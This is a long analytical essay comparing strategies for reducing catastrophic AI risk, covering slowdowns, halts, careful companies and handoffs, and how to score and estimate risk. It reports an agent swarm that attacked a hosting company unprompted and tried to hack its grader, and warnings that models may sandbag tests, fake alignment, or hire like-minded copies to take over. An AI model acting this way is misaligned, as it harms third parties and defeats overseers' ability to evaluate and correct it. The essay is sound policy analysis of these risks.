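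Whether a few months would be enough depends on how AI improves next. If most of the improvement comes from running more systems at about human level, the company gets a large workforce that people can still supervise. If each system quickly becomes far more capable than its supervisors, the company has to supervise such systems before it has reliable help. Karnofsky thought the second case more likely, though he was very unsure. Plan A would allow years to check whether AI researchers were trustworthy, while a company with a short lead has months and has to do most of the checking itself.

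Outsiders also have to trust the company, and Karnofsky admits there is no foolproof way to know whether they should. Until AI becomes truly dangerous, a company's leaders can always argue that they must move fast now to remain important enough to do good later. He considers helping an AI company the riskiest of his recommendations. He also discloses that his wife is Anthropic's president and owns significant shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

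Anthropic's version of this strategy is a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them, rather than hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For instance, when new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is only his own account, and the practices that attract recruits may not be those that do most to prevent a catastrophe. He also acknowledges that a leading company has more influence on others but speeds up the whole field.

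Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing towards it too. If Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, as he believes, spreading them is not worth the extra speed. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can raise others' standards without being in first place. Amodei answers that the effect is weaker when the company is not leading. If it is only slightly weaker, a careful company should let someone else lead.

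### Amodei's call to slow down

Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* describes an essay in which Amodei wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By September 2026, he had decided that investing in safety while AI advanced at full speed was no longer enough, and he called on the industry to slow the rate at which AI becomes more capable.

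Amodei's first reason is that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it is increasingly able to help build its successors. His second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

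His proposal has three steps, which do not have to happen strictly in order:

1. AI companies give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, so that outsiders can check whether the companies keep their commitments. Anthropic committed to this by itself.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so they would need help from their governments.
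3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

Amodei hopes a slowdown would give researchers an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. Companies would continue to train models and make technical progress during that time. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the problems that matter now. Today's models are very informative, so researchers could make good use of more time. Supporters of racing say that safety research needs capable models, and Amodei in effect answers that researchers now have them.

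Others had already suggested coordinated slowdowns. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when a model fails. Amodei wants to slow progress in general, even if no model has failed a test.

The reactions to Amodei's essay suggest that the second and third steps will be much harder than the first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the general idea and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the call. However, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first concern, since AI can speed up research inside a company even if the company never releases it.

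The third step would need the agreement of the American and Chinese governments, and neither was enthusiastic. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. China has some reason to think so. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that it cannot overtake the United States during a slowdown. Unlike Plan A, his proposal would ask China to cooperate while staying behind the United States.

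By November, Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators, and a voluntary White House accord recommended similar steps to other companies. The United States and China had agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei now proposed legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over AI research completely, and regulate the pace of progress more generally.

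Amodei still opposed a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies that the first objection does not apply to a pause that includes China, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one. If so, he disagrees with advocates of a halt mainly about what is feasible; if not, he disagrees about how dangerous AI is. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would discover this.

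### Karnofsky's playbook

Karnofsky includes a careful AI company as one of four interventions in his "playbook", which he does not think has to be a complete plan. Each intervention should help somewhat if it partly succeeds and a great deal if it fully succeeds, even if the other three go badly.

| Intervention | Partial success | Great success |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | The first human-level systems are safer, or researchers catch one deceiving them and can prove it | A cheap method that still works on AI far beyond human ability |
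| Standards and monitoring | Companies adopt voluntary rules that are easy to evade but encourage caution | Governments turn the rules into law and enforce them abroad |
| A careful company | Money for safety work and good practices for others to copy | A lead of several months for AI-assisted research |
| Information security | Stealing a powerful model becomes slow and unreliable | Secure facilities can hold even a misaligned AI that is more capable than people |

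He calls the last possibility somewhat far-fetched and has more hope for standards. Once several leading companies adopt voluntary rules, the others may find it harder to attract staff and customers until they do the same. Governments might later hire the people who wrote the rules and copy their work.

Karnofsky thinks humanity has a reasonable chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the effort to prevent one hardly grows. He therefore sees reducing AI risk as different from starting a company, which requires a plan because it certainly won't happen if nobody acts. The rest of his argument depends on this view. If each of the four interventions in his playbook removed a fifth of the risk left by the others, together they would remove about 59% of the total. That would reduce a 20% risk to about 8%, but a 90% risk only to about 37%. People who think catastrophe is the likely outcome therefore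 have good reason to want more than a playbook.

The interventions can also work against each other. Karnofsky worries that standards could slow careful companies and let reckless ones overtake them, which would remove the lead that a careful company needs for its research. He also imagines the United States enforcing standards abroad through sanctions, cyberattacks or even more drastic measures. Such enforcement would require a good deal of American power and could start the conflict that MAIM is meant to prevent.

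### Whether a developer needs a plan for superintelligence

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has defended a similar attitude in public discussions of his posts. When critics asked whether he had a plan for preventing a misaligned superintelligence, he answered that it made little sense to have a "plan" as people in AI safety use the word. His approach was to forecast capabilities and risks some time ahead, work out how to deal with them, and repeat.

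Shah denies that Google DeepMind simply plans to have AI solve alignment, which many people believe is every AI company's plan. He compares using AI for alignment research to hiring more staff, which gets more work done and brings risks that managers have to control, but which nobody would describe as his plan for AI safety. Google DeepMind has published a paper of over 100 pages on its approach, which combines better training and oversight with security measures that limit the harm if a model is misaligned anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum interpret the paper as relying partly on future AI to improve human oversight or even replace it.

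One critic extended the comparison by imagining an organisation that hires ten thousand copies of one person who thinks fifty times faster than everyone else, and lets some of them choose future employees. If the copies are untrustworthy, they can choose more people like themselves and eventually take over. Tests may not reveal which candidates are untrustworthy if the candidates know about the tests. Shah replied that human employees also cheat, flatter their managers and prepare for interviews, and that developers will have many more ways to control AI than managers have to control people. He would be far more optimistic if these were the only difficulties. But he agreed that good behaviour by current models is little evidence about whether later ones will scheme, because current models are not very capable.

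The best argument for working without a full plan is that nobody can foresee all the problems. Shah thinks detailed roadmaps suit research projects of up to about ten person-years better than large and novel ones. Critics reply that developers may get only one attempt, because a mistake with a superintelligence could be irreversible. Shah accepts that safety methods tested on AI that could not take over will at some point have to work on AI that could. But he expects that step to be much smaller than the gap between Google's Gemini 3 model and superintelligence, because it will start from the most capable AI that still cannot take over.

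The best argument on the other side came from a critic who said that governments and the public cannot judge whether to let Google DeepMind go ahead without knowing how likely it thinks its oversight methods are to fail or arrive too late, and what it would do then. By that point, it might no longer be possible to seek a pause. Shah replied that most plans contain no such estimates. He suspected that even the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, did not explain what would happen if the United Nations became deadlocked. The critic checked and found that Shah was right. But everyone could tell that the nuclear arms race would resume if the Baruch Plan failed, whereas nobody outside Google DeepMind knows what the company would do if its methods failed.

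Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "plan". When another critic offered to bet that the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had rough roadmaps from early on, Shah answered that by that standard Google DeepMind has one too. The question about failure is harder to answer this way, because a developer can leave the technical solutions open and still decide beforehand which results would make it stop and who would make that decision, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends for a government project. Under competition, it would probably need its rivals to stop as well. The technology to monitor an agreement to stop is not ready, so a developer without a full plan has a strong reason to support work on that technology before its own methods fail.

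## The criteria for ranking strategies

People who rank these strategies differently may agree about the facts but apply different criteria. A global halt would probably leave the least risk if governments adopted it. Voluntary standards are much easier to start, and a collection of partial measures still does some good if half of them fail. Nine criteria cover most of these disagreements.

| Criterion | Question |
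|---|---|
| Risk removed | How far would the risk fall if people carried out the strategy? |
| Chance of adoption | How likely are the people who would have to act to do so? |
| Performance when wrong | What happens if one of its assumptions is false? |
| Partial value | How much good would half of it do? |
| Reversibility | Could people undo it if it turned out to be a mistake? |
| New risks | What dangers does it add? |
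| Benefits forgone | Which benefits of AI does the world lose or receive later? |
| Cost and neglectedness | How much does it take, and how much are others already putting in? |
| Compatibility | Does it help or hinder other people's strategies? |

### What a strategy would achieve

How much risk a strategy removes depends on which risks the evaluator counts. Barnett and Scher count loss of control, misuse, war and lock-in. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues count takeover by misaligned AI, wars caused by competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group. They leave out misuse, which is the only danger that Barnett and Scher think a US national project handles well. An evaluator who does the same will therefore rate such a project less favorably.

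A strategy that would remove much more risk than another may still rank below it if it is unlikely to be adopted. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the landscape report defends the off switch, MIRI's fallback if a halt is not politically feasible, because few people would deny that humanity should be able to stop a potentially catastrophic technology. The off switch is more likely to be adopted than a halt but removes less risk, since it stops no AI project until governments use it. It would also become more controversial once it required foreign inspectors in American data centres.

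Michael Dickens, who reviewed part of the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, thinks both regulation and technical research are unlikely to prevent extinction. He is more hopeful about regulation, because researchers are clearly nowhere near solving alignment, while it is less clear what passing good laws would take. He points out that AI regulation is popular with the American public, though not in Congress. SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, passed the legislature but was then vetoed. That near miss in one state is reasonable evidence about the chances of similar laws but weak evidence about the chances of a treaty with China.

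Strategies also differ in how badly they fail. According to Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, a pause can work only if secret development is hard and there is a clear trigger, such as an alarming accident. AI must advance slowly enough for society to react, but not so gradually that people get used to the danger. There must also be a way to end the pause without destabilising relations between countries. If the trigger never comes, governments may never start the pause, leaving the world roughly where it would have been without the plan. If secret development turns out to be easy, the pause holds back careful developers while reckless ones continue, which could be worse than no pause.

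Barnett and Scher list seven challenges that a US national project would have to meet, including keeping its lead, keeping control of the AI, and preventing a power grab at home. If the project lost control of the AI, meeting the other six would help little. Its leaders could limit the damage if they noticed in time that an assumption had failed. But MIRI warns that models may deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities or pretend to be aligned, so the leaders might not notice.

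Karnofsky designed his playbook so that partial success would be worth having. Dickens thinks people should try to write bills that would be enough to prevent extinction on their own, because there may be only a few years left to pass them. He also likes some much weaker measures, such as a law making companies' published safety policies binding, so that a company could no longer delete a promise it had failed to keep. He concedes that this law would not prevent extinction. Its value depends partly on whether it would lead to stronger laws or instead persuade politicians that they had dealt with the problem. He briefly reviewed historical cases and found examples of both, but weak regulation led to strong regulation more often than not.

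### Side effects, costs and other people's strategies

Dickens is not very worried about imperfect AI laws, because legislators can revise them. The first environmental protections were weak, for example, and later ones were stronger. But legislators can also repeal a good law, and they may not have time to repair a bad one if transformative AI arrives within a few years. Publishing a powerful model's weights is much harder to undo, since nobody can recall all the copies. Someone who thinks publication is probably harmless may still prefer to wait, because the developer can always publish later.

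A strategy can also create dangers of its own. A government could abuse an off switch, though Barnett and Scher hope that careful design and enforcement by several countries would limit this risk. Advocacy can backfire too. Dickens believes that talk about AI's future importance encouraged people to build it, so he wants advocates to talk about its dangers. His research found that peaceful protests increased public support, while there is some evidence that violent ones backfire. He infers, without direct evidence, that milder forms of advocacy are probably safe.

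Delaying AI could lead to more deaths if AI would have improved medicine. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI could prevent all of these deaths. There are about eight billion people, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A one-year delay would then have to lower the risk by about 0.75 percentage points to prevent as many expected deaths as it allowed, and a twenty-year delay by 15 points. Dickens thinks the danger of extinction easily outweighs the harm of waiting a few decades, but his argument assumes that future generations matter about as much as people alive today. Someone who cares only about people alive today has much more reason to keep the delay short.

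AI might also protect humanity from other existential risks, which is a reason not to delay it. Dickens replies that most people who study these risks put the danger from AI at 10 to 100 times the danger from everything else combined. If the risk from AI were 10%, the others would total 0.1% to 1%. Even if AI could remove all of them, a delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by more than one percentage point.

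The resources a strategy requires include people's time and political influence as well as money. Neglectedness matters because the first contributions to a problem usually achieve more than later ones. Suppose one problem is a fifth as important as another but receives a twentieth as much money. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent, the next dollar does four times as much good on the less important problem. Dickens uses similar reasoning to recommend work on making transformative AI go well for animals, which he considers probably less important than preventing extinction. He also prefers advocacy to policy research partly because advocacy is more neglected, citing an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate.

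Neglectedness can help a funder decide where to add money, but it does not help determine which strategy the world should follow. A treaty, for example, is not a better idea just because few people are working on it. Some problems are also neglected because people tried to solve them and gave up.

People can often pursue several policies at once. Dickens notes that a single bill could require safety tests and monitoring devices on chips, restrict the training of frontier models, and control exports. Barnett and Scher point out that research into what other countries' AI can do would help both a national project and a halt. A funder who does not know which strategy governments will choose could rank such research highly even if it were nobody's first choice. But policies in the same bill may still conflict. For example, export controls that keep advanced chips from China could make China less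 willing to accept a joint halt.

### Three published evaluations

Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy compare nine "strategic visions", meaning high-level views about how to get safely through the transition to powerful AI. The visions differ in how far governments are involved, how centralised AI development is, and how AI affects relations between countries. They rate each vision red, yellow or green for its feasibility and for its effect on the three risks, and acknowledge that the ratings are subjective.

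The next step is to ask which policy objectives are desirable under different visions. Better cybersecurity at AI developers helps under almost all of them. A larger American lead over China is less valuable under visions that try to preserve an international balance of power. Delaney and colleagues also identify the cruxes that divide supporters of different visions, which are disputed questions whose answers would change which strategy someone prefers. Examples include how fast AI will progress and how much it will change geopolitics.

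This approach suits people who work on policy objectives and do not want to rely on one vision. However, an objective can seem useful under most visions just because several visions resemble each other. If five of the nine involved a centralised project, for instance, anything that helped such a project would help under most visions, however unlikely the project was. The approach can also favour an objective that helps slightly under every vision over one that is essential to the best vision.

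Barnett and Scher use the four harms themselves as their main criteria. They rate four scenarios by how much of each risk they involve:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

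Light-touch regulation, which leaves most decisions to AI companies, does badly on misuse because companies would probably release very capable models openly. Some of its supporters would rely on defensive technology, but Barnett and Scher think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against. MIRI considers war slightly less likely under light-touch regulation than under a national project, because the race would be quieter. Threats of sabotage could stop countries from racing for a strategic advantage, but countries might still build AI for economic reasons and lose control of it.

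The halt has the best rating, or ties for the best, on every danger, so it ranks first however an evaluator weights the dangers. But the ratings assume that each scenario has already come about. Barnett and Scher note separately that a halt is difficult to implement, would slow the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. An evaluator who also scored these drawbacks could rank another strategy first.

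The medium rating for lock-in covers different kinds of halt. MIRI thinks any safe path probably requires some coordination, which leaves fewer parties in control of AI. It considers the danger of authoritarian lock-in relatively low if many countries build an off switch together. The danger would be greater if the halt followed a national project that had already given one country an overwhelming advantage.

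The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, looked for policies that would strengthen Europe's position in each of five scenarios for the future of AI. It assessed twenty options by their urgency, political tractability, difficulty of implementation and performance across the scenarios. The options include measures to make Europe more competitive, protect its digital sovereignty and help it lead global governance. CFG used the same five scenarios to find the options and to test them, so it is not surprising that the options did well. Testing them against different scenarios would have been more convincing. The ranking also depends on CFG's aim of strengthening Europe's position. Someone concerned mainly with existential risk might give a low rating to measures that bring another competitor into the AI race.

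### Where scoring tables mislead

If each low rating in Barnett and Scher's table counts as 1, each medium as 2 and each high as 3, the national project and light-touch regulation both total 10. Adding the ratings this way gives every danger the same weight. The national project would rank as safer if misuse counted double, with 11 against 13, but light-touch regulation would rank as safer if war did, with 12 against 13. Equal weights also treat a high risk of war as being as bad as a high risk of losing control of AI, although only loss of control would probably lead to extinction.

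Overlapping criteria can count the same harm twice. A race to build AI makes both war and loss of control more likely, so scoring racing separately would penalise a national project once for the race and again for its effects. Barnett and Scher avoid this by treating racing as a cause of the four harms instead of as a separate criterion. CFG's criteria of political tractability and difficulty of implementation could also overlap, because a measure that needs the consent of many governments may score badly on both.

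Harms can also exclude each other. MIRI expects that even if the United States won the race to superintelligence, power would eventually pass to the AI. If so, a human dictatorship could not be permanent. Adding a high rating for lock-in to a high rating for loss of control therefore overstates the total danger, although both would still be worth worrying about.

Evaluators often rate feasibility as if political will were fixed, when their readers might be able to change it. Suppose a funder could raise the chance of a treaty from 2% to 6%, or spend the same money to raise the chance of an equally valuable law from 50% to 51%. The treaty would be the better use of the money, even though the law is far more feasible. Light-touch regulation is easy to implement because it is the default, so a funder who supported it might change very little. Barnett and Scher also doubt it can last, because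 they expect governments to take more control as AI becomes important to national security.

Feasibility also changes over time. MIRI warns that controls on AI chips will become much less promising if the supply chain expands before governments act. A useful rating would therefore include a date and an assumption about how hard people will try to implement the strategy. Even with excellent estimates, ranking strategies requires judging how bad each outcome would be.

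### Disagreements about values

Two evaluators could agree on the probability of every outcome and still rank strategies differently because they value the outcomes differently. Suppose AI took control permanently but let people live long and comfortable lives. This could be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because humanity might lose most of its potential. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* also includes disempowerment and dystopia among catastrophic risks. But someone who mainly wants people to survive and be comfortable might find the outcome tolerable.

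Suppose, for example, that one strategy carries a 10% chance of extinction and no chance of permanent disempowerment without extinction, while a second carries a 4% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of such disempowerment. An evaluator who considers disempowerment half as bad as extinction would prefer the first strategy, because the second is equivalent to a 14% chance of extinction. An evaluator who considers it a tenth as bad would prefer the second, because it is then equivalent to only a 6% chance of extinction. The two strategies are equally good if disempowerment is 30% as bad as extinction. If evaluators published their probabilities separately from their judgements of how bad each outcome is, readers could substitute their own values.

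Barnett and Scher have less need to settle this question because they think loss of control would probably end in extinction. The question matters more to people who expect that humanity would survive. It also affects how to judge *AI 2040*, in which governments deliberately give aligned AI the final say over some matters. Some people would consider that a success, while others would object to any arrangement that humans could not reverse.

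People similarly disagree about power in human hands. Delaney and colleagues count the concentration of power in a small group as a severe risk, alongside AI takeover. If an American national project succeeded, the United States might be able to force other countries to accept an international regime under its leadership. Barnett and Scher consider possible lock-in a strong reason to avoid such a project. Some supporters would see American dominance as the project's purpose, at least if the alternative were Chinese dominance.

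People who fear AI takeover more than dictatorship may accept considerable centralisation, since a single project is easier to supervise and doesn't have to compete with domestic rivals. They may reason partly that people can eventually overthrow a dictator but not a superintelligence. That factual claim is doubtful when the dictator controls a superintelligence. But even people who agreed that both kinds of rule would last forever could disagree about which was worse, and about whether either was worse than extinction.

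Evaluators also differ over whose interests count. Dickens suggests that an AI aligned with human values would probably be good for animals, but his illustrative probability of 80% leaves a 20% chance that it would not. If people kept control of AI and used it to expand factory farming, the outcome would count as a success in most comparison tables. Someone who gives animals substantial weight might consider it a disaster, and would rank strategies partly by whether people could still change course after the danger of extinction had passed.

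## Estimating how much risk a strategy removes

One way to rank strategies is to estimate how many percentage points of risk each would remove. This requires estimating how likely the world is to end up in various situations, such as a verified agreement or an open race, and how likely a catastrophe would be in each. A strategy can help by making a safer situation more likely, or by making a particular situation less dangerous.

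### The calculation

If situation *i* has probability *p*(*i*) and the risk of catastrophe in it is *R*(*i*), the total risk is the sum of *p*(*i*) × *R*(*i*) over all the situations. The situations must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility.

| Situation | Probability | Risk in that situation | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified agreement | 15% | 7% | 1.05 points |
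| Careful company with a short lead | 45% | 45% | 20.25 points |
| Open race | 40% | 70% | 28 points |
| Total | 100% | | 49.3 points |

Suppose a political campaign makes the agreement 0.1 percentage points more likely and the short lead 0.1 points less likely. The campaign then removes 0.1% × (45 − 7), or 0.038 points of risk. A research project that cuts the risk under the short lead from 45% to 44% removes 45% × 1, or 0.45 points, nearly twelve times as much. To match it, the campaign would have to make the agreement about 1.2 points more likely. If the agreement replaced an open race instead, 0.7 points would be enough, so the increase needed depends on which situation the campaign makes less likely.

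The value of such a shift does not depend on how likely the agreement already is, as in the earlier comparison of a treaty with a law. But the value of research that helps in only one situation is proportional to the probability of that situation. A technique that people could use only under an agreement would be worth a third as much, per point of risk it cut, as one for the short lead.

The two kinds of effort also overlap. If the campaign shifted ten points of probability from the short lead to the agreement, it would remove 3.8 points of risk. If research cut the risk under the short lead from 45% to 30%, it would remove 6.75. Together they would remove 9.05 points rather than 10.55, because each reduces the amount of risk the other can remove.

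### Greenblatt's levels A to E

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) sorts situations by the level of political will and suggests a plan for each. Several of the plans end in a handoff, in which people let AI systems take over the work of making later systems safe.

| Level | Who is willing to act | What they can spend on safety | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI advances slowly |
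| B | The US government | A lead of 1 to 3 years | Concentrate on safety during the lead |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then make a quick and perhaps makeshift handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited amount of computing power | Get useful research out of AI and prepare a handoff that is plausibly safe |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing | Build political will |

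Greenblatt estimates that the risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7% at level A to 75% at level E. By those estimates, moving one percentage point of probability from E to A would remove 0.68 percentage points of risk. He nevertheless concludes that most effort should go into the plans for levels C and D, and he stresses the role of AI companies' staff and leaders.

The formula helps to explain why. At level A there is little risk left to remove. If level A were 10% likely (an invented figure), a perfect alignment method that worked only there would remove 0.7 percentage points. At level E there is plenty of risk but hardly anyone to carry out safety work, so the only useful work is building the political will for it. At C and D, a few people inside companies could act on good advice, and they would have little time or computing power to waste. This reasoning depends on C and D being fairly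 likely. Someone who expected almost no effort from anyone would have more reason to work on political will.

Greenblatt's levels are easy to confuse with the lettered plans in *AI 2040*, which are choices for an American president. As Kokotajlo explained to 80,000 Hours, Plan D means doing nothing to slow the race. Under Plan C the United States gives up a few months of its lead for safety, and under Plan B it also tries to slow China down, perhaps by sabotage. Greenblatt's level B requires a lead of one to three years, however the government obtains it.

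The two schemes are closest at level C. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote a technical roadmap for a company in a Plan C situation, which another writer summarises in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*. They assume that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead and that its leaders would accept a delay of several months. Even then, they consider a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome". They therefore want the company to also use its AI to gain more time, for example by demonstrating dangers to governments or inventing better ways to verify an agreement. This work lowers the risk at level C and also makes A and B more likely, so an estimate that counts only one of these effects is too low.

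The same formula can be applied to Kokotajlo's figures. The scenario puts the chance of Plan A at 5% to 20%, and he told 80,000 Hours that the risk of total catastrophe is roughly 15% even if Plan A happens. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues. Suppose that means 60%, and that this is the risk whenever Plan A does not happen. The total risk is then about 58% if Plan A has a 5% chance and 51% if it has a 20% chance. In both cases, raising the chance of Plan A by one percentage point lowers the total risk by 0.45 points. His 15% is not directly comparable to Greenblatt's 7%, because one refers to total catastrophe and the other to an AI takeover.

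### Plans that need several things to go right

Some people estimate the risk that a plan would leave by listing everything that has to be true for it to work. Michael Dickens, in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (2026), criticises plans he calls depth-first, in which each step relies on a condition of its own and one false condition ruins the whole plan. His example is Google's safety plan of April 2025, which he thought was the best from any leading AI company. Dickens lists eight of its conditions and adds that there are many more:

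1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. Once new capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out how to make them safe.
3. Someone can tell which level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests reveal dangerous capabilities if a model has them.
5. Google can align the AI that helps with alignment research, or can easily spot misalignment, or can manage without alignment.
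6. Google spends enough of its computing power on alignment research instead of something more profitable.
7. An AI good enough to solve alignment does not itself threaten humanity's existence.
8. An AI short of superintelligence is able, in principle, to solve alignment.

If a plan depends on eight independent conditions and each is 90% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9^8, or about 43%. If each is 80% likely, the chance is about 17%. A plan can therefore be more likely to fail than to succeed even though each of its assumptions is probably true.

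Independence means that learning whether one condition holds would not change the probability of the others. That is doubtful here, because several of the conditions depend on how hard alignment is. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that each condition has a 99% chance of holding if it is easy and an 81% chance if it is hard. Each condition is still 90% likely overall, but the chance that all eight hold is about 55%, rather than the 43% implied by independence. If we know only that each condition is 90% likely, the chance that all eight hold could be anywhere from 20% to 90%.

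Dickens would prefer breadth-first plans, which include backup actions that still work if an assumption proves false. He approves of the "or" in the fifth condition for this reason, and of Google's safeguards against a misaligned model. But backups are less useful when their chances of success are correlated. Three independent measures that each have a 50% chance of working give an 87.5% chance that at least one works. If alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each measure has an 80% chance of working when it is easy and a 20% chance when it is hard, the figure falls to 74%. Wrongly assuming independence usually makes estimates of success too low for a long chain of steps and too high for a set of backups.

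The blogger titotal gives an example of how much this can matter in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. In 2015, Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and 0.5^6 is about 1.6%. Trump won the nomination, and titotal thinks the most likely mistake was overlooking that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next.

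The number of conditions is also a poor guide by itself. Dickens acknowledges in a footnote that their joint probability is what matters. Five independent conditions at 90% each give a 59% chance of success, while two at 50% give only 25%. He suggests that the halt favoured by Barnett and Scher depends on the fewest conditions, but the pause that Parikh analyses has at least four. Examining any plan more closely will reveal more conditions, so a fair comparison has to examine each plan in equal detail.

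A plan can also succeed when one of its assumptions is false. If Google's tests missed a dangerous capability, staff might still notice it in use and respond in time. Multiplying the eight probabilities leaves out the chance that people would change course, because it assumes that any one failure would defeat the plan.

### Where the probabilities come from

Engineers use similar methods to study accidents. A fault tree combines possible failures with "and" and "or" to find the smallest sets of failures that would cause a disaster. An event tree follows what might happen after something goes wrong and gives each branch a probability. For catastrophic AI risk, however, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, found that people have become better at writing scenarios but have few systematic ways to assign probabilities to them or compare their importance.

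Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. There are no past cases of extinction caused by AI to work from, whereas an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. There is also no theory of technological progress and politics comparable to the physics that researchers combine with records of small impacts to estimate how often large asteroids strike. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median estimate of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting other kinds of events, was 0.38%.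 Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

The wording of the question can matter even more than who answers it. titotal describes a survey in which college graduates gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. In a follow-up, researchers first gave examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked for the risk in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. A confident-looking percentage may therefore depend heavily on the format of the question, though the survey does not show that specialists' estimates are equally unstable, because the respondents were not specialists.

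A good record on other questions would not settle which estimates to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. Telling them apart by their scores with 95% confidence would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks for a lifetime without anyone noticing. This is a serious problem when choosing between estimates of 1% and one in a million. It matters less for a dispute between 7% and 75%, where the difficulty is that the event can happen only once.

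Role-playing exercises offer some evidence about the risk in particular situations. The AI Futures Project has run about a hundred, and in about ten of them the players began with an informal agreement between the United States and China to pursue something like Plan A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these went much better on average, although some still ended very badly. Ten games are too few to estimate the risk, since two disasters in ten would be unsurprising whether the true rate was 10% or 40%. The exercises can show how governments and companies might react to each other, but in the ordinary games the person playing the AI decided whether it was aligned, so they provide almost no evidence about how hard alignment is.

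Errors also grow when people multiply uncertain estimates. If each of five estimates is typically wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about twelve. If all five are wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 243.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest about the future of AI, Bates tries to include this uncertainty in the calculation instead of using a single value for each input. Bates estimates the risk from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, well below the contest's range of 7% to 35%, and argues that averages are misleading when the inputs are this uncertain and that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%.

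That last claim can be true even if the average is high. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 30%. The risk is probably below 3%, but the ordinary average is 12.6%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the values instead of adding them, gives about 4%. One participant in the discussion of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* preferred a geometric mean of the odds as a default but accepted that there was a reasonable case for the ordinary average. For a single person's uncertainty about *R*(*i*), the formula requires the ordinary average, because a 40% chance of a 30% risk contributes 12 percentage points whatever the other possibility is. A geometric mean makes more sense for combining several people's forecasts.

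### How a ranking can go wrong

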